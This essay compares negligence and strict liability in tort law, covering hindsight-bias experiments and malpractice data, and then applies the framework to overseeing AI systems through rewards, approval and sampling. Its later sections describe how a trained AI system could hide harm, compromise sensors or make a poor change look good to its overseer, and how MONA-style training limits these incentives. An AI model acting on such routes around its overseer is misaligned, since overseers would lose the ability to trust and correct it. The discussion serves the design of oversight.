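Mario Rizzo, an economist at New York University, denied that courts could weigh costs and benefits at all. *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of his 1980 article *Law Amid Flux*, lists his reasons. Technology keeps changing, it is unclear what people could have foreseen, and there is no objective measure of social cost, so courts that try to fine-tune behaviour need information that doesn't exist. He preferred strict liability because courts could then rely on ordinary ideas of who caused what, which he thought would make verdicts more predictable and lead to more settlements.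 He also thought courts should avoid searching for the cheapest cost avoider, so he would have objected to Calabresi and Hirschoff's test as well.

Rizzo (1985), in *Rules Versus Cost-Benefit Analysis in the Common Law*, builds on Friedrich Hayek's view that the common law developed without anyone designing it. To balance interests properly, a judge would have to trace all the effects of a decision, including how it interacts with other decisions and with cases nobody has yet imagined.

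Rizzo illustrates this with compensation for emotional distress. Nineteenth-century courts awarded it only to people whom the defendant had also physically struck. Later courts extended it to people who had been in danger, and then some extended it to close relatives who saw the accident. Each step followed naturally from the one before, but no judge at the start could have predicted where they would lead.

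This is a good argument against judges who think they are steering society, but it is weaker against the ordinary negligence case. A court that considers one untaken precaution has to estimate two probabilities, not every consequence of its ruling. If social cost has no objective measure, it is hard to see how a court could measure the harm in many strict-liability cases either. Rizzo had also abandoned optimal care as a goal, so his case for strict liability can't support the economists' claim that strict liability leads to optimal care with less knowledge. He is most convincing about new technologies, for which even the two probabilities may be guesses.

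### Knowledge that lawsuits and experience produce

Rizzo takes the court's ignorance as given. Some writers reply that negligence cases are one way people learn about precautions. *Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel 2016) uses the example of a tugboat radio that costs 7. Without the radio, there is a 10 in 1,000 chance of losing a boat and cargo worth 1,000. With it, the chance is either 1 in 1,000 or 9 in 1,000, and the owner thinks these equally likely. The owner can pay 2 for a study that shows which is correct. The table gives the owner's expected cost, assuming that courts judge the radio correctly after an accident.

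| Owner's choice | Bill under strict liability | Bill under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| No study, no radio | 10 | 5 |
| No study, radio | 12 | 7 |
| Study, then a radio if it is worthwhile | 11 | 5.5 |

The owner does nothing under either rule. That is the right decision for one boat, but with a hundred owners the study is worth 1 per boat, or 100 in all, and still costs only 2. No owner has a reason to pay for it, since the other ninety-nine would get the answer free.

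But after an accident, a customer who has lost 1,000 and must prove negligence will pay 2 for an expert's report that has an even chance of winning the case. If the court then rules on the radio, every owner can read the ruling. A customer under strict liability wins without the report, so she has no reason to commission it.

The example depends on the owners being small. By Hemel's figures, a strictly liable owner of three boats would pay for the study, since it would cut the total bill for all three from 30 to 29. Under negligence, an owner of two boats would pay for it. Hemel accepts that a few dominant firms might investigate without a lawsuit. He also admits that most cases settle, that a court may decide a case on another ground, such as causation, and that a jury may announce who won without saying why.

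Courts can also publish mistakes. Hemel's example is The T.J. Hooper, a case about tugs without working radios. Scholars who later reviewed the record concluded that at least 90% of East Coast tugs had radios, although Hand thought they weren't customary.

Negligence may also bring out facts about what the injurer did. In Lando's example, a dog bites somebody. Under strict liability the victim gets the same money whether or not the dog was on a leash, so she has no reason to mention the leash. The owner's insurer may want to know, because the policy may exclude unleashed dogs. Under negligence she will say that the dog was unleashed, unless her own insurance has already covered the whole loss. Lando reports that insurers do receive much of their information from victims in negligence cases, and gives the example of homeowners who photograph building work as it proceeds. Negligence has this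 advantage only if the victim saw something relevant, and the neighbour under the glass roof probably didn't see whether the crew had checked the cables.

Goeschl and Pfrommer argue that strict liability may discourage so many people from using a new technology that nobody learns about the risks laboratory tests can't reveal. People discover those risks only when enough of them use the technology. The argument doesn't involve court findings.

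One of their illustrations is a genetically modified crop that may spread to neighbouring farms and lower the price of the harvest there. Suppose there are ten thousand farmers, whose gains from planting it range evenly from nothing to 10, and an even chance that the crop is harmless. With the best precautions, each planting costs 12, of which 6 is care and 6 is expected harm. Under strict liability nobody plants, because nobody gains as much as 12. Under negligence, a farmer who spends 6 on care owes nothing, so the four thousand who gain more than 6 will plant. Their plantings cost society an average of 4 more than they gain, or 16,000 in total. If four thousand plantings are enough to show whether the crop is safe, there is an even chance that all ten thousand farmers can plant without precautions the following year and gain 50,000 between them. That chance is worth 25,000 on average,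 which is more than the 16,000 lost in the first year.

In the model, negligence is better when the stakes are high and nobody would use the technology if they had to pay for its harm. If enough people would use it anyway, strict liability remains the better rule. But to apply negligence, the regulator has to know how farmers' gains are distributed, how likely the crop is to be dangerous and how many plantings would show whether it is, which is much more than an ordinary negligence court needs to know. Under negligence, the neighbours also bear the harm while everybody else learns from it. Under strict liability, a subsidy of 6 for each planting would lead the same four thousand farmers to plant, and the neighbours would receive compensation, but the regulator would need the same figures to set it.

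## How well people judge care and measure harm

Psychologists, doctors and lawyers have tested how well people judge care and measure harm, and most of the experiments concern care.

A negligence court decides after an accident what the injurer should have done before it. Knowing about the accident can distort that judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias makes the accident seem more likely than it did beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by asking people how probable the possible outcomes of various events had been. People who knew what had happened gave that outcome a higher probability than people who didn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly, even if the judge has estimated the probabilities correctly.

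Suppose the crane firm spends the optimal 50 on care, but a beam falls anyway. The neighbour's lawyer argues that the firm should have used a third line, which costs 15 and cuts the chance of a fall from 2% to 1.5%, reducing expected harm by only 5. A judge with hindsight bias thinks the chance must have been 8%, and that a third line would have cut it to 6%. The line then seems to save 20, so the judge applies the Hand formula correctly to the wrong figures and finds the firm negligent. A judge with outcome bias accepts the 2% and the 1.5% but still thinks worse of the firm than if the beam had held. Requiring judges to write out the calculation would expose the outcome bias but not the hindsight bias.

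### Decisions and how they turned out

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, isolated outcome bias by telling people the probabilities. In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions, some of which differed only in how they turned out. In one, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. On a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the man lived and −0.05 if he died. Across all matched pairs, they rated the success higher 44% of the time and the failure higher 9%. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome ought to count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias too.

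Later experiments tested other explanations for the bias. Students might have thought that a doctor whose patient died was a clumsy surgeon or had information they lacked, so in one version the hospital's staff operated and the instructions ruled out any further information. The bias remained, and it also appeared in a case about money, where a man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. Students rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from 30 to −30.

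In the last experiment, 111 students imagined a classmate choosing a deck of cards for both of them, with each winning $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. The classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card but not after a red one, because a red card suggests that the unknown deck has plenty of red. The students therefore had a reason to prefer a classmate who lost both draws to one who won both. Yet when the classmate won both, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. When the classmate lost both, 3 became more willing and 12 less. The others didn't change their minds.

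The first experiment had only twenty students, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it online with 692 people in a preregistered study, without having each person judge both versions. Outcomes again affected the ratings. The paper also cites evidence that basketball coaches are more likely to change strategy after a loss, even a narrow one that gives them no useful information.

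Experience doesn't remove the bias either. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* reports a study in which 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors in the Netherlands scored the trainees' reasoning in six ambiguous cases. The versions of each case differed only in the last sentence, which gave the patient's outcome. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, which was close to failing because a score of 5 or less counted as insufficient.

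Outcomes can be fair evidence, though. Baron and Hershey note that a judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably suspect after a bad result that the danger was visible, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide it. The law article *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* describes outcome bias as the assumption that people who cause accidents have been careless. In moderation that assumption is sound, for the same reason that a court can sometimes infer negligence from the accident alone. The experiments rule out this inference by telling participants everything the decision-maker knew. A court never knows all of that, so some of what looks like bias in a courtroom may be good reasoning.

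### The same precaution before and after a flood

The experiment closest to a negligence trial is in Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). In it, 76 Stanford students listened to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. If ice or debris lodged under the bridge in winter, the river could flood. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. The researchers told the students to apply this test.

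Twenty-five of the students sat as members of a planning committee and decided whether to hire the operator, and 6 of them (24%) chose to do so. The other 51 sat as jurors after the city had gone without an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery, and 29 of them (57%) held the city liable. A city could therefore have made the same choice as most of the committee members and still been held liable by most of the jurors.

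The jurors also put the yearly chance of a flood higher than the committee members did, as hindsight bias predicts. But jurors who found the city liable gave an average of about 18%, and committee members who wanted the operator gave about 16%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who decided the other way averaged about 7% in both groups. Some participants may therefore have decided first and then picked an estimate above or below 10% to match their decision. If so, outcome bias could have produced part of the gap.

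The experiment doesn't establish which group was right. According to the testimony, the river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge, and the witnesses disagreed about how often boats broke loose. Nobody could calculate a true probability from that testimony. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that people may underrate a danger before it materialises, so the jurors could have been nearer the truth. Even then, the city would have had reason to feel unfairly surprised by a finding of negligence.

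The judge also warned about half of the jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways the winter could have gone. Of these jurors, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who heard no warning. Earlier experimenters had reduced hindsight bias by making people state reasons why things might have turned out differently, which is harder to arrange in a courtroom. Some scholars have proposed not telling the jury about the accident until it has ruled on care, but jurors in a lawsuit will guess that something went wrong.

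The participants were students who decided alone and weren't told about the plaintiff's burden of proof. Real jurors would be told, which should help the city, so the 57% may be too high. Kamin and Rachlinski cite work in which adults called for jury service judged police searches much as students did. Both groups were more sympathetic to the man who sued if the search had found nothing, although the search's legality didn't depend on what the police found.

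Judges also show hindsight bias. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave American magistrate judges an account of a lawsuit and told each group a different outcome on appeal. When asked which outcome had been most likely beforehand, the judges tended to pick the one they had been told. Kip Viscusi found in 1998 that judges were less susceptible to this bias than jurors.

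Language models may judge care much as people do. Yonathan Arbel compared the two for *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025), using randomised experiments with more than 10,000 simulated judgements. In negligence cases, some models gave more weight to social cues than to economic efficiency, as the human participants did. A model that judges as people do might also share their biases. Researchers could test for this by describing the same conduct to the model with different outcomes, as Kamin and Rachlinski did with students.

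### Doctors judging doctors

Malpractice cases depend heavily on what other doctors think of the care. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and caused either a temporary or a permanent injury. For each case they wrote a second version that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They randomly divided the cases into two sets and gave them to 112 practising anaesthetists, who didn't know the purpose of the study. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised that share by 28 points. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

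These reviewers were specialists judging work they did every day, and all of them knew that something had gone wrong. They differed only in how severe they thought the injury was, and that difference changed many of their verdicts.

Not every study of doctors finds that a patient's outcome affects judgments of care. One survey asked primary care physicians and specialists whether the doctor in a malpractice case should have referred the patient to a specialist. Changing the patient's symptoms affected their answers a lot, but changing the outcome had little effect. The survey asked about one concrete step, as a court does when a plaintiff names a precaution the defendant did not take, whereas Caplan and colleagues asked for an overall impression of the care. The more specific question may leave less room for the outcome to affect the answer, although nobody seems to have compared the two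 kinds of question directly.

Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthetists reviewed 48 reports and agreed about whether care was appropriate far more often than chance would predict. But reviewers will agree just as well if a severe injury biases them all in the same direction.

### What malpractice insurers paid for

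Experiments on invented or altered cases can't show how often real disputes end in the right result. For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues had doctors review a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. The doctors spent an average of 1.6 hours on each file and decided whether a medical error had caused the injury.

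The reviewers found an error in 889 claims, and insurers or courts had paid 73% of them. They found an injury but no error in another 515, and 28% of those had led to payment. Including the 37 claims with no injury, the outcome matched the reviewers' view of the merits 73% of the time. The share of claims paid rose steadily with the reviewers' confidence that an error had occurred, from 19% where there was little or no evidence of error to 84% where error was virtually certain.

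These figures mostly reflect bargaining, since only 15% of the claims reached a verdict, though the parties would have had a possible verdict in mind. At trial, plaintiffs won 9% of the claims without an error and 43% of those with one. If the reviewers were right about which claims involved errors, the more common mistake at trial was to find for a doctor who had made one. Hindsight bias would not lead one to expect this. The plaintiff's burden of proof may explain some of it, and so may the fact that parties usually settle the clear cases.

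The reviewers' judgments are an imperfect standard. The files showed which claims had been paid, and although Studdert and colleagues told the reviewers to ignore this, it may have made them more likely to find errors in paid claims, which would make the system look more accurate than it is. The reviewers also knew how badly each patient had fared, and Caplan and colleagues had found that reviewers tend to judge care more harshly when the outcome is worse. Some of the unpaid "errors" may therefore have been reasonable decisions that turned out badly. Medical error also isn't quite the same as legal negligence.

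A second doctor reviewed a tenth of the files without seeing the first review. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement on whether there had been an error was 0.63. It was 0.80 in surgery and 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnoses, where the fault is something the doctor didn't do. When Studdert and colleagues left out the 23% of files that the first reviewer had called close, agreement rose to 0.80. So in most cases the experts could judge care fairly reliably once they had the complete file.

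The average claim closed five years after the injury, and for every dollar that went to patients, another 54 cents went to lawyers, experts and administration. That money also paid for disputes about causation and the size of the loss, so only part of it was spent on judging care.

### Putting a sum on the harm

Evidence on how well people measure harm comes mainly from damages for pain, which make up about half of the total award in some kinds of injury case. The classic study is *Valuing Life and Limb in Tort* (1989), by Randall Bovbjerg, Frank Sloan and James Blumstein. According to Avraham's *Putting a Price on Pain-and-Suffering Damages* (2006), they collected jury awards from Florida and Kansas City and sorted them by the severity of the injury. Severity explains part of the difference between awards, so juries aren't picking sums at random. But too much remains unexplained for a defendant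 to predict what a given injury will cost, which was the main concern of Bovbjerg and his colleagues.

Jury awards for similar injuries vary partly because of the instructions American jurors receive. Judges tell them to compensate the plaintiff reasonably, and a standard instruction describes their "collective enlightened conscience" as the only real measure. Jurors generally can't be told what other juries awarded for similar injuries. English courts largely stopped using juries to set these awards in 1966 because the amounts weren't uniform or predictable.

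Kaplow and Shavell showed that variation in awards needn't distort incentives if the average award is right and injurers can't foresee whom they will hurt. Some evidence suggests that the average is roughly right. An analysis of more than 1,200 jury awards for product injuries and assaults found them predictable, though highly variable. The awards implied a value of about $1.4 million to $3.8 million for a life, within the range that economists infer from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs.

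But the average can also change for reasons unrelated to the injury. Avraham cites an experiment by Edward McCaffery and colleagues in which jurors who imagined themselves in the plaintiff's place awarded about twice as much. Courts mostly forbid lawyers to ask jurors to do this, though some allow them to suggest a sum per day of pain and multiply it by the plaintiff's life expectancy. If two reasonable ways of asking the question give answers that differ twofold, a court has no market price to check them against.

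*Assessing Punitive Damages* (1998), by Cass Sunstein, Daniel Kahneman and David Schkade, suggests why sums of money vary so much. Jury-eligible participants read accounts of personal injury cases, rated how outrageous the defendant's conduct was and how severely to punish it, and then named a dollar amount. They largely agreed on the ratings but not on the amounts. The ratings had an upper limit, while the dollar amounts had none, and participants had no guide to what a middling case was worth.

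Punitive damages are a penalty rather than a measurement of harm, and no fact about the victim makes one figure correct, so this result can't show that juries misjudge losses. It applies to awards for pain and grief only by analogy, because jurors there must also turn a feeling about severity into dollars without a reference point. It doesn't apply to the neighbour's roof, because a glazier can provide the repair cost.

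Malpractice payments can also depend on doubts about care. In the data of Studdert and colleagues, patients who received money averaged about $522,000 when there had been an error and $313,000 when there hadn't. Claims with and without errors involved a similar mix of injuries, and about a quarter of each group involved a death. The gap therefore probably reflects plaintiffs with weak cases settling for less. Anyone who uses malpractice payments to measure harm is partly measuring the strength of the evidence on care.

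None of these studies tests whether harm is easier to judge than care, because none measured both tasks on the same cases against a known right answer. Their results are also in different units, so a 31-point fall in the share of reviewers who approve of an anaesthetist's care can't be compared with a doubling of an award for pain. The cases differ in difficulty too. Baron and Hershey chose an 8% death rate because a pilot study showed that it made the decision look hard, and research on damages concentrates on pain and punishment because losses such as a broken window are easy to price. A fair test would use one set of accidents, from broken windows to the death of a child, and have separate groups judge the care and value the harm, some of them without knowing the outcome.

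### Negligence that drifts towards strict liability

A jury that infers carelessness from a flood needs to know only that the flood happened and whose bridge caused it, which are the same facts a strict-liability court needs. To the extent that hindsight and outcome bias decide cases, deciding negligence in practice takes less knowledge than the legal standard requires.

Negligence is also less useful when hindsight affects verdicts. If a verdict mostly reflects the fact that a flood happened, other cities can't learn from it whether a bridge operator is worth $100,000, so precedents become a poorer guide to good care in an industry. The parties still pay experts to argue about care. Negligence normally protects careful injurers from awards that are too high, but they lose part of that protection if courts sometimes hold them liable anyway.

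Kamin and Rachlinski expect biased verdicts to make injurers spend too much on safety, though that depends on whether extra care still improves their chances in court. If courts found injurers negligent after every accident, negligence would become strict liability.

The evidence suggests that negligence drifts only partway toward strict liability, since 43% of the jurors excused the city even after the flood. If severity sways verdicts as it swayed the anaesthetists, expected damages would also rise faster than the harm, which does not happen under strict liability. Suppose courts blame a careful doctor 20% of the time after an injury with damages of 100, and 50% of the time after one with damages of 500. The doctor expects to pay 20 for the first injury and 250 for the second, which is 12.5 times as much for five times the harm. Under strict liability the doctor would pay 100 and 500, and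 a negligence court that made no mistakes would charge nothing for either.

Some legal scholars want to correct for hindsight bias by lowering the standard of care or demanding stronger proof of negligence, and the most extreme proposal is immunity from liability. To choose the size of the correction, a lawmaker would have to know how strong the bias is in real courts, and experiments with students and written cases can't measure that. In malpractice, the correction could easily make things worse. By the reviewers' count, 236 claims that involved an error went unpaid, while 145 that involved an injury but no error led to payment. A stricter test of proof would leave more claims that involved an error unpaid.

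## The overseer of an AI system in the place of the court

Jurors in a negligence case know that something went wrong, because people sue only after it has. The overseer of an AI system, who may be a person, a group or another model, can judge the system's actions before they have had any consequences.

Suppose an online shop uses an AI system to change its payment software. Before each change goes live, a programmer judges whether it is sound, given what anyone could find out that day by reading the code and running tests. This is an approval-time judgement, which assesses an output by what people can know when the system produces it. The shop could also let the change go live and see what happens. If some customers pay twice the following month, the shop traces the fault to the change and marks it as bad. This is a consequence-based judgement, which assesses an output by what it led to.

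Negligence and strict liability can lead to different verdicts on the same change. A sound change can cause double payments because a bank altered its own software the same night, and a careless one can do no harm because nobody uses the feature it broke.

The research organisation Ought makes a closely related distinction between supervising a system's process and supervising its outcomes. In one of its examples, an AI system advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. Developers can train it towards decisions that look good in hindsight, as measured by later returns, or towards decisions that look good to a human supervisor who examines them thoroughly beforehand.

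### Rewards in place of damages

Most penalties for AI systems aren't payments. In reinforcement learning, a system tries an output and receives a number called a reward, and training then makes outputs with high rewards more likely. The reward may come from a measurement, such as whether a program passes its tests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from people who rate or compare outputs. Usually a second model learns to predict their judgments, so it can score many more outputs than people could read.

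Overseers have other ways to intervene once a system is in use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a decision, and retraining or redesigning the system. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is doing what the paper calls real-time oversight, while a designer who watches the same system's results over many patients and eventually retrains it is doing systemic oversight.

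The table sets the accident model beside the payment software.

| Accident model | Crane over a glass roof | AI system that edits payment software |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator | Judge or jury | Programmer, group of reviewers or another model |
| Injurer | Building firm | The system, or the training that shapes it |
| Care | Checked cables, a second line | The quality of the change, given what could be known |
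| Cost of care | Money and time | Computing time, delay, useful changes not made |
| Harm | A broken roof | Customers pay twice |
| Damages | 1,000 paid to the neighbour | A lower reward, a rejected change or withdrawal of the system |

Optimal care is less than the most care possible. A system that refused to touch the payment software would never cause a double payment, but it would be useless to the shop.

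A negligence court decides whether care met the standard, but an overseer can score the changes an AI system makes on a scale, giving one a 6 and another a 7 according to the harm she expects from each. Small differences in quality then make small differences in the penalty, whereas an injurer's liability jumps when care falls just below the due care standard. To score this way, the overseer has to estimate the expected harm of every change.

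### Where the comparison holds

Shavell's advice that a poorly informed state should wait before stepping in applies strongly to an AI system that knows more than its overseer. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes the match between the Go champion Lee Sedol and the program AlphaGo. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer scoring each move as AlphaGo made it would have marked that one down, but to score the result, the overseer would only have needed to know who had won.

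Consequence-based judgement also encourages precautions that the overseer doesn't think to look for. If the system could avoid double payments with a check that the programmer has never heard of, a penalty for double payments gives it a reason to add the check, but her approval doesn't. Strict liability likewise gives the crane operator a reason to pause in the wind.

But the result of a Go game is exact. Farquhar and colleagues point out that where the measure of success may be faulty, a strategy that nobody understands may score well for two different reasons. It may be better than anything people have discovered, or it may have led to an unfamiliar situation in which the measure no longer tracks what people want. They don't think overseers can reliably tell which has happened. The system's extra knowledge therefore favours judging it by its results only to the extent that the overseer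 can trust how those results are measured.

An overseer can often observe an AI system's care more easily than a court can observe a person's. A court has to reconstruct what the crane crew did from receipts and memories, while the shop can keep every change and a record of the information the system had. The shop can also give the system the same task a hundred times and count how often the fault appears, which a court can't do with a driver. But the record may not show why the system wrote what it did, and the overseer still has the harder job of working out what it should have written.

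### Where it breaks down

A building firm rigs the second line because it expects to have to pay damages if a beam falls, so the rule can work without any beam falling. A system that learns by trial and error changes only after some of its outputs have earned low rewards. If the rewards depend on consequences, harm has to happen, at least in a simulation, before the system can learn from it. *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital, describes an agent that works more like the firm. The agent estimates how its overseer would rate each possible action after long consideration, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. It acts on a predicted verdict, like a builder who has read the judgments in earlier cases.

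A penalty also has to reach the training process to affect the system. If a radiologist corrects a report and nobody sends the correction to the developer, it won't stop the system from making the same mistake again. Courts can raise awards to make up for suits that victims don't bring, but a larger penalty wouldn't help here because it still wouldn't reach the training process.

An AI system has no assets to lose either. This is less of a problem during training, because an overseer can subtract any number from the system's reward. But training methods usually limit how far one reward can move a system, so a penalty a thousand times larger doesn't have a thousand times the effect. Once the system is in use, the harshest penalty is withdrawal, which is the same whether the system did 1,000 of harm or 1,000,000. Victims must seek payment from the company.

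The activity level has no clear counterpart for an AI system, because users and companies mostly decide how often the system acts. A penalty on the system therefore does little to reduce risky uses unless the system can decline requests. Even then, the overseer has to decide what reward to give it for declining.

The proof that strict liability produces optimal care also assumes that the injurer picks whatever costs it least, which a trained system may not do. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method removes a reason to misbehave but doesn't guarantee good behaviour. If developers have given a system a "character", it may pursue strategies that reinforcement learning didn't directly encourage. The overseer can therefore set every reward correctly and still get conduct that the accident model wouldn't predict.

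The most serious difference is that the system may be able to influence its judge. In the accident model, a firm can lower its bill only by taking care, doing less or paying less. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, drop this assumption for courts and regulators. In their model, firms use bribes, intimidation or delay to escape a penalty when doing so costs less than the fine. They observe that "Because strict liability uses less information, it requires a larger fine."

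The crane firm will rig the second line only if it faces payments of at least 750 per roof under strict liability, or 500 under negligence. Because the line costs 30, an inspector who catches one missing line in ten needs a fine of only 300. If the firm could escape any penalty by spending 600, strict liability would fail, but negligence and inspection would still work. A rule that requires the court to know less can therefore give the injurer more reason to corrupt the court. Glaeser and Shleifer use the model to explain why the United States turned from courts to regulators as industrial firms grew between 1887 and 1917. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* objects that firms can subvert regulators as well, so neither courts nor regulators are always preferable.

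Rewards raise a similar problem. Suppose a system gains 1 from each careless output, and one careless output in fifty does visible harm. To deter carelessness, the penalty for visible harm has to be at least 50, and the system avoids that whole penalty if it hides the harm. Ought expects that systems trained on outcomes will eventually compromise sensors or corrupt institutions if that becomes the easier way to a high score.

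The system can influence approval too, but approval gives it less to influence. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to maximise r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ the reward for the next, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. It therefore has an incentive to influence everything that later rewards depend on, including the instruments that measure them. Under MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), the system maximises only the present reward plus the overseer's approval, which is her estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

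Farquhar and colleagues prove that training of this kind removes the incentive to control later states and rewards, but leaves an incentive to control the approval. A system that edits payment software would gain nothing by tampering with next month's count of double payments, but it would still gain by making a poor change look good to the programmer. They add that letting the system explain its action before she scores it can make this kind of deception more likely. The protection also requires that her approval not depend on the results she later sees. Otherwise the system again has a reason to arrange what she will see.

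Finally, some harm can't be undone. The shop can refund a double payment, much as damages can pay for the neighbour's new roof. But if a change deletes the only copy of the shop's records, a lower reward won't bring them back, and retraining protects only other shops. According to Shavell, the law's answer in such cases is to prevent the act, for instance by fencing a reservoir or by an injunction, a court order to stop a dangerous activity. A programmer does much the same when she rejects a change before it goes live, which she can do only if she judges it at approval time.

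### Counting the judgements

An adjudicator's burden depends on how many judgements it makes and how hard each one is. Strict liability should bring more cases to court, partly because victims often don't sue a careful injurer under negligence, but each negligence case should cost more. Shavell cites evidence that many malpractice plaintiffs drop their cases once they learn that the doctor probably wasn't negligent.

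Strict liability may bring more suits than negligence but take less time on each, so either rule can take more hours in total. Suppose a thousand careful lifts break twenty roofs. If all twenty neighbours sue under strict liability and each case takes 40 hours, the total is 800 hours. If only five sue under negligence and each case takes 150 hours, the total is 750. These hours are invented, and a small change in them would reverse the order.

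Under both rules the court ignores the 980 lifts in which nothing fell. An overseer who judges every output has to decide whether the conduct was good enough, as a negligence court does, but as often as a regulator who inspects everybody. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, compares the costs of the two approaches with an example about restaurants. Sprinklers cost $2,000 and lower the risk of a fire from 4% to 1%, a fire does $100,000 of harm, and checking whether a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500. A regulator who inspects every restaurant spends $500 on each. A court that checks only after a fire spends an average of $5 per restaurant, because the threat of damages leads restaurants to install sprinklers and only 1% then burn.

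A regulator can save money by inspecting at random. If the fine is $100,000, inspecting 2% of restaurants is just enough to make sprinklers worth buying, and the inspections cost an average of $10 per restaurant. Waiting for fires is still cheaper, because a restaurant without sprinklers is four times as likely to end up in court as one with them, while a random inspection is equally likely to fall on either. Shavell adds that courts can examine each case in more detail because they examine so few.

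The next table applies the same reasoning to an AI system, using invented figures. The system produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 do harm.

| What the overseer does | Time for each | Total hours | Hours with a 1% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every output when the system produces it | 2 minutes | about 33,300 | about 333 |
| Investigates the 1,000 harms, if they announce themselves | 5 hours | 5,000 | 50 |
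| Follows up every output to look for harm | 30 minutes | 500,000 | 5,000 |

Strict liability looks only at harm, and in court it leads to more cases that are each cheaper to decide. In this example, judging by harm leads to fewer cases that each take longer, because the alternative is to judge every output. An investigation takes 150 times as long as an approval, so waiting for harm saves work as long as fewer than one output in 150 does harm. But the 5,000 hours of investigation begin only after the harm, while the 33,300 hours of approvals give the overseer a chance to prevent it.

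The saving also disappears if the harms aren't evident without a search. The overseer then has to follow up all 1,000,000 outputs to find the 1,000 that did harm, which takes fifteen times as long as approving them all, even before she investigates the harms she finds. Follow-up would be quicker than approval only if it took less than two minutes per output, which an automatic count of double payments might achieve. Approval can also take much longer than two minutes if, as Farquhar and colleagues suggest she might, the overseer bases it on prediction markets or entire research projects.

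A 1% sample divides every total by a hundred, but what the overseer gets for her time differs from row to row. If she judges 10,000 outputs at approval, about ten of them will be harmful, and about 990 other harmful outputs will go out unexamined. If she follows up 10,000 outputs, she will also find about ten harms, and the work will take as many hours as investigating all 1,000 harms would if she didn't have to search for them. Ten harms are enough for a rough estimate of how often the system does harm, although chance could easily make the count five or sixteen.

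Whether a sample is enough to correct the system depends on how training treats the unscored outputs. If training counts them as successes, each penalty has to be a hundred times larger, like a court's award when only one harm in a hundred leads to payment. If training leaves them out, and the system can't tell which outputs the overseer will score, the sampled rewards push it in the right direction without any multiplier. But the system has fewer examples to learn from, and a consequence-based sample would include only about ten penalties.

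Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a system that takes 99% of its actions without review. For the other 1%, a second algorithm may challenge the proposed action, and only then does a human operator score both the proposal and the challenge. The second algorithm acts like a plaintiff by selecting the cases to be judged. If it challenged one in ten of these actions, the operator would judge 1,000 of 1,000,000 outputs, which would take about 33 hours at two minutes each. She would still rely on the second algorithm to detect what was wrong, and the unreviewed 99% would include nearly all the harmful outputs, so the scheme suits only harms that somebody can repair.

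## Judging an AI output before its effects are known

A programmer who judges an AI system's change to a shop's payment software before it goes live can't know whether it will make any customer pay twice, so she has to predict how it will work with real customers and banks. She also needs to know what else the system could have written, because whether a clumsy change is careless depends on how much work a better one would have taken. And she may need to know things the code doesn't show, such as whether the system ran the tests it reported, or whether it noticed a fault and left it in.

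A negligence court has to find out much the same about a crane firm, but it can start from the accident. After a beam falls, the neighbour's lawyer knows to ask about cables and second lines, while the programmer has no such clue to the one bad line of code among hundreds. However, she doesn't yet know the outcome, so hindsight can't distort her view of the risk.

### Choosing between two outputs

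Developers often ask people to compare two outputs instead of grading one. Suppose the system offers the programmer two ways of handling a payment that seems to have failed. Change A retries the payment after ten seconds. Change B first checks with the bank whether the original payment went through. She can see that B removes a risk and adds a short delay. She doesn't need to know the best possible change to compare the two, just as a court considering one untaken precaution doesn't need to know the optimal level of care. If the system keeps offering variations and she keeps picking the better one, its changes can improve step by step.

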